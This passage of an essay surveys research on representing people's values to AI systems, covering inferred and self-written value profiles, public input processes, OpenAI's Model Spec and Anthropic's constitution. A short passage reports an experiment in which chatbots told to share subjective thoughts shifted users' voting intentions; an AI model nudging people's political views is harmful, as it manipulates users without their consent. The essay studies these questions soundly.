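Several studies from 2026 build on this work with different methods. *ExpertIVS* (2026) uses the same survey as IndieValueCatalog but replaces the list of statements with a written profile of each person. Wang, Ren and colleagues instructed copies of a model to act as 14 sociologists, one for demographics and 13 for areas such as religion, security and economics. Each copy summarised the person's answers in its area, and the summaries together formed the profile.

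The study covers 480 people in 12 countries. When a model used each person's profile to fill in the questionnaire the profile was based on, it was 90.8% accurate. This measures how much the profile retained, not how well it predicts anything new. Accuracy was 99% for views on corruption but 78% for economic values, where answers often depend on small differences of degree that are hard to put into prose.

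The more relevant test hid one area of a person's profile at a time and predicted their answers in that area from the rest. Predictions from the written accounts were 5.3% more accurate than those from IndieValueCatalog's lists of statements. This seems to conflict with Sorensen and colleagues' finding that raw ratings work better than profiles. Training may explain the difference. Sorensen and colleagues trained their decoder to use raw ratings, while ExpertIVS relied on a general-purpose model, and models without that training make poor use of long lists of answers. A good summary may help them because some of the interpretation is already done.

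*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written description with 32 numbers derived from a person's survey answers. The system uses these numbers to adjust a language model's internal calculations as it answers. For 848 people in Britain and the United States, it predicted unseen answers 2.6 points more accurately than prompting the model with all of the person's known answers. On questions that divided people, the two methods were about equally accurate.

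Xu and colleagues say that such numbers represent a person better than a written profile does, but the profile in that comparison was a list of answers, not a summary. In their more direct test, with simulated diners, the numbers scored 4.4 points higher than a sentence describing each diner's true taste for spicy and vegetarian food, but only matched a sentence that also gave the exact strength of each taste. Ordinary prose is imprecise about degree, which was also the weakness of ExpertIVS on economics.

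VISTA's most useful finding is that a system may need to ask only a few questions. It chooses each question by how much the answer should improve its other predictions, and stops when further questions would add little. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after about eight of 131 questions, with 94% of the improvement from asking them all. On a smaller American survey about science, medicine and general beliefs about the world, it stopped after a quarter of the questions, with 62.5% of the improvement.

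On the American survey, personalising the predictions lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on questions where the person held the majority view, though it improved accuracy overall. A model given information about someone's unusual values can wrongly predict that she will hold unusual views on everything.

The numbers are also harder to inspect. Xu and colleagues found that the main direction in which the numbers varied on the World Values Survey corresponded to religious traditionalism, but the company couldn't show a user her 32 numbers and ask whether they described her fairly.

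In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) built value profiles for 22 demographic groups instead of individuals. They used 5% of the OpinionQA data to score how strongly each group's answers expressed various values, then had models predict the group's most likely answer to other questions. Across three models, giving the profile instead of only the group's name improved accuracy by 2.3 to 4.5 points on average. Some improvement was to be expected, because the profile contained real data about the group. For region, however, profiles made two of the three models less accurate.

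### What an inferred profile can get wrong

Different values can produce the same ratings, so an encoder's profile is often a guess. The encoder may produce the same profile for the believer and the atheist who objected to the same joke for different reasons. If that profile fits the believer, it will probably mispredict the atheist's reaction to a joke about the country's largest church.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but their instructions to the encoder make it worse by encouraging speculation. Some of the resulting descriptions go well beyond the evidence. For example, one encoder read someone's ratings of comments and suggested that the person was "Possibly politically left-leaning". A wrong guess like this may barely affect the accuracy of predictions about comments, but it could matter a great deal if the company used the profile for something else.

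The profiles were all in English, so nobody knows how well the method works for people who think about their values in another language, or whose values don't translate easily. The judgments were also mostly choices from a short list. Xu and colleagues note that people's stated values are only modestly related to what they do, and that general moral values predict everyday behavior less well than values about the specific situation. A profile may therefore predict how a user would rate a joke without predicting whether she would tell it.

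Nobody asked the people in Sorensen and colleagues' datasets whether their profiles were right, a check the researchers list as future work. Predictive accuracy can't replace that check, because a profile could predict someone's ratings well even if that person would reject the reasons in it.

*Value Faces* (2026) describes a dashboard that showed participants which values a system had inferred from how they presented themselves in different relationships. When a result surprised participants, they checked the evidence behind it, which sometimes made the inference easier to understand and sometimes revealed missing context or a mistake by the system. Most participants had technical backgrounds and were comfortable reading charts, so other users might accept a mistaken profile more readily or be unable to find out where it came from.

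## Should people describe their own values to AI systems?

A model wrote, based on the new user's twenty ratings, that she objects to jokes that humiliate ordinary believers. The company could show her this sentence and ask whether it is right, or ask her to write her own. Sorensen and colleagues propose that people might write their own profiles, but every profile they tested on human annotators was inferred from ratings.

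The finding that model-written profiles keep over 70% of the usable information in someone's ratings doesn't apply to profiles people write themselves. A model works from the ratings and can describe any pattern in them, including habits the person has never noticed. A person writing about herself relies on memory and on how she would like others to see her. Her profile might predict her ratings less well than the model's, or it might do better because she knows things that twenty ratings don't reveal. But there are also reasons to ask her that don't depend on accuracy.

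### Correcting, withholding and reconsidering

One argument concerns mistakes:

1. Any description of a person's values may be wrong.
2. The person often knows things about her reasons that her ratings don't show.
3. She can read and change a written description, but not the numbers inside a model.
4. So a system that relies on a description of her values should let her correct it.

If the believer and the atheist got the same inferred profile, either could correct it in one line. The argument supports a right to correct a profile more than a need to write one from scratch, since a user who finds the model's version accurate can leave it alone. It also assumes that the system will use the corrections, which would have no effect if the company kept basing its predictions on the user's clicks.

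A second argument is that people have a claim to decide who learns what they believe. Inference overrides that decision, because a model can guess someone's politics from their ratings of comments about something else. People who write their own profiles choose what to reveal, so a company should ask rather than infer where it can. Sorensen and colleagues raise this point against their own method. The argument holds only if the company stops inferring, since otherwise people's answers add to the information it already has.

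They also compare editing a profile to what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which people test general principles against their judgments about particular cases and revise either until the two fit. The argument has three premises: people's judgments sometimes conflict with their principles, they can resolve a conflict only if they notice it, and what they accept after resolving it can more justifiably be called their values. If these premises are true, a system should show people their judgments next to a description of their values and let them change both.

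Suppose the user writes that nobody should be humiliated for their faith, and the company points out that she gave top marks to three jokes about a millionaire television preacher. She may decide that the jokes were crueller than she had thought, or she may keep her ratings and narrow the principle to believers who have no power over others. She would not have noticed the conflict from her description or her ratings alone, which is a reason to collect both.

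Reflection can also make a person's past ratings a worse guide to their next one. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to predict the person's behaviour, but arguably an improvement for a system meant to represent them.

### Does it matter that people choose their values?

Sorensen and colleagues' most ambitious argument is that people don't choose the country they were born in or the economic opportunities they had, but can choose their values, at least to some extent. They appeal to the spirit of luck egalitarianism, the theory that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others because of circumstances they didn't choose. Written out, the argument is roughly this:

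1. People don't choose many of their demographic traits.
2. People can choose their values, or at least endorse them on reflection.
3. It is unfair for people to be worse off because of things they didn't choose.
4. So it is more justifiable to represent people by their values than by their demographic traits.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the third premise is about disadvantage and the conclusion is about which facts should represent a person. Describing someone by her age doesn't by itself make her worse off. The argument also needs a premise about the purpose of representation.

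If an AI system is meant to act as a user would want, her values matter because they are hers, whether or not she chose them. A luck egalitarian will want to know about her unchosen traits if the purpose is to protect her from unfair disadvantage, since those traits often cause it. For example, a company whose filter wrongly flags a dialect as abuse needs to know which of its users grew up speaking it.

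Emphasising choice could harm the people the argument is meant to help. Luck egalitarians usually hold people responsible for disadvantages that result from their choices. If the believer chose her faith, someone could reply that she also chose to be hurt by jokes about it and should put up with them. She would then have a stronger claim to protection if she said she couldn't help believing, but it would be odd to make her prove that.

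The second premise is also doubtful. Sorensen and colleagues accept that unchosen factors influence people's values, and a woman from a devout family may never have decided to believe. People more plausibly endorse their values than choose them, but they can also endorse traits they didn't choose. A woman born deaf may consider her deafness central to who she is, and write in her profile that jokes about sign language bother her more than jokes about God. A system that ignored her deafness because she didn't choose it would misrepresent her.

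Even if these objections are right, people should have a say in which facts about them an AI system considers, whether those are values, demographic traits or both. This simpler argument supports self-description without assuming that values are better to use than demographic traits.

### How much can a model learn by asking?

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways for people to describe themselves. In the summer of 2024, an AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, asking about their lives and their views on society and following up on their answers. The participants also wrote a short paragraph about themselves, completed the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes) and a personality test, and played five games for real money.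 Two weeks later, they repeated the survey, the test and the games.

In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received different information about each person and predicted their answers to 150 of the survey questions:

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% |
| Five demographic facts, including politics | 60.4% |
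| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People's answers aren't perfectly consistent, so 79.5% is a more realistic target than 100%. The interview and survey answers together closed about two-thirds of the gap between that figure and the result for demographics.

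The self-written paragraph was barely more useful than knowing nothing about the person. Predictions based on it also matched the model's guesses from demographics 15.6 percentage points more often than they matched the person's real answers. But the result doesn't show how well a paragraph about values would work, because the researchers had asked for personal background, personality and demographic details instead. Someone who writes about her job and her three children, for example, reveals little about her views on religion.

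Interviews may have done better because they were much longer, with participants speaking about 6,500 words on average, or because the interviewer asked useful questions. Length doesn't fully explain the interviews' accuracy, because randomly removing 80% of a transcript lowered it only to 67.1%. The interviews contained explicit answers to about one in ten survey questions and evidence for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported the same advantage over a self-written paragraph in the original 2024 analysis, so it isn't specific to the newest model.

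Three of the researchers have since founded a company that sells simulations of people, and others have interests in this or a similar business. The researchers collected the data and did the first analysis before the company was founded, but revised the study afterwards.

Other researchers have had less success. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, studied "digital twins", language models set up to imitate particular people. The abstract of the published version, reprinted by The Living Library, describes 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes towards hiring algorithms. Each twin drew on the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model without personal information, and their answers correlated with the real people's at 0.20 on average.

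The choice of test questions may explain some of the difference. Park and colleagues covered subjects such as family, work and politics in both their interviews and their survey, and they warn that an interview about fashion would be of little use for predicting how someone exercises. The company would probably learn more by asking its user about humour and religion than by asking for her life story.

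### What people reveal without being asked

In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, the Reddit study described earlier, demographic details were the most useful kind of disclosure. This is weaker evidence against self-description than it seems, because the researchers found the disclosures by searching people's comments for certain phrases, and demographics scored only slightly higher than attitudes (58.6 versus 57.4, compared with 56.0 when no information about the person was used).

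The "attitudes" were a poor substitute for values, because the search accepted almost anything that began with words like "I think". It included "I think thats a good plan", which refers to something outside the comment. The "demographics" covered much more than a census form would. One comment described its writer as an omnivore who often cooks vegan food. Such identity statements were more common than age or gender among the demographic comments the system selected, so the winning category already contained a good deal of self-description.

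Neither the Reddit study nor the one by Park and colleagues compares a person's own statement of values with a profile that a model inferred from the same person's judgments. A company would need this comparison to decide which of the two to use for prediction.

### Asking what a good answer would do

Describing one's values in general is hard, so OpenAI researchers asked people about specific chatbot requests. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each of them up to 20 invented requests. For each request, participants ranked four responses and then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. A negative rating meant that the chatbot should avoid something, and a rating further from zero meant that the participant cared more. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria.

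One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some criteria called for an answer without moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another called for the Islamic context that helps explain the practice. Rankings alone would not have revealed this disagreement.

The researchers released a full set of about 15,000 criteria and a shorter version with up to four popular, compatible criteria per request. The short version includes neither of the conflicting criteria about religion for the polygyny question. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among their participants, so it could still leave out the values of people in the minority, even if they explained them carefully.

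To test the criteria, the researchers had 982 people, including 297 newcomers, rank new responses to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the response that better met the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria matched the group's overall ranking on about 75% of pairs. They therefore contain information about what people want, and more about the group's preferences than about any one member's.

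This test combined everyone's criteria, so it doesn't show whether one person's written criteria would predict that person's own choices. The researchers could check this, because they collected both rankings and criteria from the original participants.

### From slogans to value cards

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) worry that people asked for their values will offer slogans. They define values as the criteria people use to make choices and care about for more than practical reasons. When someone chooses a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, checking that it is open is a practical matter, but wanting it to be quiet enough for a real conversation reflects something she values.

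In one study, 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics, each picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. They then discussed with GPT-4 how a chatbot should respond. If someone began with "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to when making them. It then listed these considerations on a card, which the participant could edit until it seemed right. Almost all participants (97%) ended up with a card.

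The researchers then combined the cards without averaging them. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which someone moves from one participant's value to another's, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for the kind of situation in the story, such as advising someone in distress. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

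The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method originally used to rank web pages, which gives a value more credit for being judged wiser than a highly ranked value. If one participant judges value A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A, both judgments help D. On the abortion question, this method moved a value called "informed autonomy" towards the top as more people's judgments came in, whereas counting direct votes would have moved it slightly down. Informed autonomy was the most common value in 60 conversations with participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. This is a single example, but the method seems to have given weight to relevant experience without anyone deciding in advance who the experts were.

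About 89% of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought their value had ended up in a fair position after seeing one value that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. But the study didn't test how well the cards predict what people would decide, and people can feel well represented by a card that predicts their judgments badly. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may reflect how the stories were written, a risk that Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. They had not yet trained a model on the graph, and didn't know whether the method would work in countries with very different cultures.

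### When people have learned to expect little

Gabriel's worry about people reconciled to having little applies to what they write as well as to what they choose. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses people who stop wanting what they can't have. Martha Nussbaum has described women in India who accepted lower pay than men as simply the way things were. A user who has been abused online for years may likewise write "I don't mind insults, you need a thick skin online", and the filter would then let the abuse through.

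Ratings don't avoid this problem, because the same woman would probably rate the insults as harmless, and a model would infer that insults don't bother her. An interviewer could at least ask her about a written statement. Nussbaum argues that everyone should have certain basic opportunities, whatever they say they want. Following this view, the company could offer her protection from threats and harassment by default and make sure she knows about it, without rewriting her profile to say what she ought to feel.

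### Do people know why they judge as they do?

In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice. The user may similarly believe that she objects to cruelty when she is really reacting to swear words.

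Park and colleagues' money games give this objection some support. When predicting how people would share or invest real money, using interviews was no more accurate than using demographics or assuming that everyone made the average choice. The researchers suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

This is a serious problem for prediction and a good reason to keep using people's actual judgments, but it is less serious for representation. "Please ignore swearing and remove jokes that humiliate people" is an instruction about how she wants the filter to work, and it can be sensible even if swearing has influenced her past ratings. People often make rules for themselves because they don't trust their immediate reactions.

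### Who is good at putting values into words?

Self-description could favour people who find writing easy. Hitzig and colleagues note that their participants differed in how well they could explain what they wanted. The researchers also used language models to remove unclear or contradictory criteria, so people who wrote less clearly had less influence on the result.

Spoken interviews may help. Park and colleagues found that replacing transcripts with bullet-point summaries lowered accuracy by less than one point, which suggests that the model relied more on what people said than on how well they said it. When the model had both interviews and survey answers, its accuracy differed by 2.7 points between the best- and worst-predicted education groups, compared with 6.9 points when it had only demographics. However, people without a high-school diploma made up 2.3% of the sample, against a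 target of 10.6%, and all the interviews were in English.

Helping people describe their values also influences what they say. A chatbot that drafts a value card may supply ideas the person would never have had, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that ready-made criteria may anchor people's answers. A company can reduce this risk by letting users answer before it offers suggestions.

### Can people game the system?

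A user who describes her values to set her own filter has little reason to lie, because she would get a filter she doesn't want. This changes when descriptions affect a default for everyone. In CoVal's full version, a criterion's weight is

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

If 16 people give a ready-made criterion an average rating of 4, its weight is 4 × 2 = 8. A self-written criterion is rated only by the person who wrote it, so one person can give theirs a weight of 10 by rating it 10. Participants in a research project had little to gain from exaggerating, but an organised group trying to influence a commercial chatbot would have a lot to gain.

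Klingefjord and colleagues hope that asking people about their past choices makes values harder to fake than opinions. They claim this only for sincere people who repeat slogans, and leave deliberate manipulation to later work. People can also vote dishonestly when comparing AI outputs, so both methods need to be designed with strategic answers in mind. A bully can tell his chatbot that he values fearless satire, so protections for the classmate he bullies can't depend on his profile.

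### What a description gives away

A leaked page about someone's faith and politics would do more harm than twenty leaked ratings of jokes. European data protection law gives extra protection to information that reveals religious beliefs or political opinions. Park and colleagues worked with their university's ethics board for more than six months and warned participants that complete anonymity would be hard to achieve. They promised to honour deletion requests for 25 years and have not released the interviews.

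The user can protect herself by leaving things out of her profile, but this isn't much of a choice if the filter works badly for people who reveal little. The company should ask only for what the filter needs, which may be a sentence about humour rather than an account of her beliefs. It could also store the profile on her own device.

### Losing sight of groups

If the company records only what individuals say they value, it may not notice that its filter works worse for some groups than for others. Members of a disadvantaged group may not mention the group in their profiles, or may not know that other people get better treatment. Sorensen and colleagues accept this objection and recommend continuing to collect demographic data to check for unfairness, even when values represent individuals better.

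In Park and colleagues' study, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted racial groups was 1.8 points wider with interviews alone than with demographics. When the researchers added survey answers, the gap between people who attended religious services more and less often was still wider than with demographics (3.9 points versus 2.7). These differences are small, but the researchers could find them only because they had recorded race and religious attendance. The company can keep such information separate from the profile, use it for audits, and let the user decide whether to mention it in her own description.

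## What must still be decided for everyone, and who decides it now?

Suppose the company with the moderation filter had an honest, accurate description of every user's values. It would still have to make four choices for everyone: how the system behaves towards users who say nothing, what it refuses to do to other people, where to set a threshold that all users share, and how much each description counts when descriptions conflict.

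### What a perfect description leaves open

A user's description of her values helps only if the system has it. A visitor who hasn't logged in hasn't provided one, and another user may prefer to keep hers private. The chatbot still has to answer them, and it can't do so neutrally. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), an analysis of 300,000 conversations with Claude models, points out that any reply to a question with no universal right answer, such as whether to take a new job, reflects some values.

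The values in those replies can influence what people think. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes an early 2024 experiment by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues in which people discussed politics with several chatbots. The researchers told the chatbots to include their own "subjective thoughts", but did not tell them to persuade anyone. People of all political orientations became more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points.

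A user's description also can't settle how the system treats third parties, such as the bullied classmate. The classmate's own description would show that he objects, but the system can't refuse every request that somebody objects to, or it could never help a customer write a bad restaurant review. Somebody has to decide which objections are serious enough to limit what users can ask for.

Personalisation also fails when everyone shares one output. Suppose the filter removes a post once a certain share of users would find it offensive, and five users want that share to be 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 100%. If they vote between two cut-offs at a time, each choosing the one closer to their own, 30% beats every alternative. The average of the five is 40%. A cut-off of 55% minimises the largest gap between the cut-off and what any user wants. The company still has to choose between these rules, even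 though it knows exactly what all five users want.

The company could give each user a personal cut-off and hide the joke only from those who object. That would solve part of the problem, but the company would still have to decide for everyone whether to suspend the account that posted it. Hiding the joke from a believer also does little for her if her neighbours are passing it around.

The company's remaining choice is how to weight the descriptions. It could count them all equally, or give more weight to people with more at stake, such as the believer who gets threats. It may also unintentionally give more weight to people who write more, because a model has more to work with in two pages about someone's beliefs than in one line.

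### What OpenAI lets developers and users change

OpenAI makes these choices in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. It published the current version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't cover. According to OpenAI, as summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. Developers who build products on the models direct them within those boundaries, as do users.

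In OpenAI's Model Spec, a "chain of command" settles conflicts between instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes how much authority each kind of rule has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October version with the previous one and found this hierarchy essentially unchanged.

| Kind of rule | What it takes to change it | Example |
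|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Developers and users can't change it | Refusing to help make a bomb |
| User-level default | An explicit instruction | Approaching questions objectively |
| Guideline | An explicit instruction or a hint from the context | Tone |

OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks the model to insult him for fun. The Spec has a default against abuse, but the request generally overrides it. By the same reasoning, a woman who asks for crude jokes about her own religion should probably get them.

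A model may use a value profile differently for the two kinds of default. Under the October Spec, style should adapt to what people prefer, so a model can pick up from earlier chats that a user likes dry humour. She can also ask for a particular political perspective, but according to Newsroom America, the model should not infer that she wants one from what it thinks she would like to hear. An inferred profile that reads "possibly politically left-leaning" therefore shouldn't change how the model explains a tax proposal, but one that she wrote herself and gave to the model as an instruction presumably could.

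The Spec also limits what a model may do with its guesses about a user's deeper wishes. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it warns that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

The hard rules provide most of the protection for third parties. OpenAI says these mostly forbid contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm, breaking the law and undermining the chain of command. Mowshowitz reports that the October version puts more emphasis on illegality and on exposing private information. A cruel but legal joke about a classmate doesn't clearly fall under any of these. The classmate has to rely on the Spec's broader guidance that the model should consider the foreseeable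 consequences of its actions and the circumstances of the people affected.

Broad guidance leaves much to the model's training. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the Spec requires in difficult cases. If that is right, the Spec is least informative about the cases where people's values differ most. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

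OpenAI (2025) conceded in an earlier version that the defaults would not work for every user and context. The company says it has few hard rules because training a model to obey only the instructions OpenAI considers good for society would make OpenAI a judge of morality on a very broad scale. This is a good reason to let users change most rules. But deciding which ones they can't change is also a moral judgement, and OpenAI makes it for everyone.

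Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and dozens of people have written parts of it. A group drawn from departments such as research, policy and law approves the final text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI is asking members of the public where they disagree with the new balance. They can comment but don't have a vote.

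### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's equivalent is a document it calls a constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced a new version in January and described it as a crucial part of training. The document itself, *Claude's Constitution*, describes itself as the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude, and all other guidance and training should be consistent with it. It covers the general-access models, but some specialised models don't fully fit it. The acknowledgements credit many people inside and outside Anthropic, as well as several Claude models, but the intentions it sets out are Anthropic's.

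Mowshowitz says that OpenAI mainly gives its models principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. For questions without an agreed answer, Anthropic says that no document can anticipate every value that might come up, and that it tries to cultivate "good judgment and sound values" instead. This may work better for a joke that nobody foresaw, but it also makes the default harder for outsiders to check, because they cannot look up what counts as good judgement about blasphemy.

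There is also no single default. Anthropic found that the values Claude expresses vary by model and by language, and notes that each model reflects a slightly different approach to character training. Two users who share the same values but don't tell Claude what they are could therefore get replies that reflect different values because one writes in Hindi and the other in English.

Constantin notes that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026. A user can now compare several rulebooks and look for a company whose defaults suit her, but the classmate can't choose which chatbot the bully uses.

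### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic had already tried letting other people write the rules. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

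Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". After 30 votes, they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that training on principles couldn't satisfy.

To choose among these, the researchers grouped participants by how they had voted, which produced two groups, and scored each statement by

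group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

If 95% of one group and 40% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.38. If the groups were the same size, about two-thirds of all participants would support it, enough to win an ordinary vote. The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723, the score a statement gets with roughly 85% support in both groups. The rule keeps a large group from imposing its wishes on a small one.

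The number of groups matters here, as it does for the weighting rules described earlier. A statement with 86% support in each of two groups scores 0.74, above the cutoff of 0.723, and gets in. If the software had found three groups with the same 86% support, the score would have been 0.64. The researchers set the cutoff by taking the best-supported statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, not by deciding how much agreement was enough.

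A constitution selected in this way contains little about what people disagree on. Participants agreed on most of the statements, but a proposal about mocking religion that split the two groups would have been excluded, and something other than the constitution would have had to determine how the model handled the subject.

The researchers then trained one copy of a model on the public's constitution and an otherwise identical copy on Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias than the other on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did equally well at mathematics and general knowledge. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence at length, while the other model refused to answer.

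The public's model was nevertheless worse at matching the public's opinions. On OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues' set of American survey questions, it scored two to three points lower than the other model for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, in keeping with the participants' demand for impartiality. People evidently don't always want a chatbot to answer as they would, which is a problem for any audit that treats matching a group's survey answers as proof that a model represents the group.

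The participants voted, but the researchers controlled most of the rest of the process. They wrote 21 opening statements, seven inspired by Anthropic's constitution, decided which statements to remove, merged similar ones and reworded the results as training instructions. Huang and colleagues disclose these decisions and tried to limit their own influence, for example by having several people merge statements independently. The sample comes closer than most annotator pools to the representative panel that Coyne's authority model requires. But the process lacks the other half of that model, because nothing in it obliged Anthropic to use the public's constitution in its products.

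### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI later asked people in more countries about its own rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. As in the CoVal project, they ranked chatbot responses. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

Participants never read the Model Spec. To test whether they agreed with it, OpenAI had one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

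The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the model had already been trained on human preference data. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that earlier training. The average also doesn't show how the disagreement was distributed. It would be 80% if everyone disagreed with a fifth of the rankings, or if four-fifths of people always agreed and the rest never did.

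Some of the disagreements came from ambiguous wording, which OpenAI could clarify, while others called for a change of principle. Researchers and AI models drafted proposals, which OpenAI reviewed internally. It adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside as wrong in principle or impractical. It said that a change was less likely to succeed the higher the rule stood in the chain of command, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users can't override.

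The reviewers weighed participants' preferences against safety policy, planned products and risks that the survey could not reveal. Participants had judged individual political replies, but OpenAI's policy also considers the risk of someone using the model for targeted persuasion on a large scale. Participants also had not weighed erotica against children's safety or the danger of users becoming emotionally reliant on a chatbot. These are reasonable grounds for not simply adopting the most popular answer, but OpenAI could have explained the risks to participants and asked them again. It also did not check its final proposals with them.

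The survey also looked for preferences that most participants shared. OpenAI recognises that some disagreements reflect cultural divides where "no single default will satisfy everyone", and suggests it might one day offer several defaults based on different value systems. Someone would still have to decide which default a new user gets.

### Sending an agent to argue for you

Few people have time to discuss rules for AI, and companies can't show the public all the relevant information. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested a way around both problems. An AI agent interviews a person, then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other people's agents. Another agent, the "policy writer", drafts the group's decision and revises it after each round.

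In a preregistered study, meaning that the researchers published their hypotheses in advance, 746 Americans divided a budget between four priorities on questions of AI safety. On privacy, for instance, they had to split the money between limiting government surveillance, requiring consent for the use of personal data and two other aims. Each participant tried three procedures in random order:

- *Direct discussion.* The participant argued in person with four AI agents playing other people.
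- *Pluralistic agents.* The participant's own agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion.
- *Single AI.* One model interviewed the participant and wrote the policy without any discussion.

Participants compared the three on a ten-point scale, giving direct discussion 7.6, the agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The difference in perceived fairness between sending an agent and taking part in person was not statistically significant.

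The 68% depends on how the researchers measured satisfaction. It comes from a questionnaire that participants completed after each procedure, on which the agents scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single AI and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it. The same calculation gives 58% for the direct comparison and 40% for ratings that people gave during the discussions. The agents did better than the single AI on all three measures, but how close they came to matching direct discussion varied.

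The participant was also the only human in the "direct" discussion. When asked to imagine a discussion with other people instead, participants were evenly split between preferring that discussion and preferring an agent. Most thought their agent had represented them accurately, but one complained of having "no agency" after the short interview, and another felt the agent had been "steamrolled".

Participants also changed their minds more when they argued for themselves. Their own budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 when an agent argued for them. The difference is small, but people who send an agent have less chance to hear an argument and reconsider, and giving people that chance is much of the reason for holding a discussion.

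A separate experiment examined which agents got their way. It used no human participants. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions between agents representing invented people, and measured influence by how close the final budget was to the one each invented person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

If someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 for each priority, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

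Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. They also gained influence by stating their preferences in numbers, but gained less if they exaggerated the numbers. Agents that spoke later did better, as did those running on Claude Opus 5. Agents running on Mistral Large did worse than the rest.

Giving everyone one agent therefore doesn't give everyone equal weight. Someone who cares more about a question may have a good reason to send a more insistent agent, but people who don't care more can send one too. In the study with real people, participants with less cooperative agents liked being represented by an agent more, relative to speaking for themselves. If such a system decided anything important, users would have an incentive to make their agents stubborn and long-winded, and those who left the settings alone would lose influence.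 Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, but haven't tested this. Whoever sets those limits, chooses the models and writes the instructions for the policy writer has considerable power over the result.

### Which public?

Each of these projects drew a sample and treated it as the public. In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) considers several groups that could count as the public and argues that the choice among them affects which concerns seem important.

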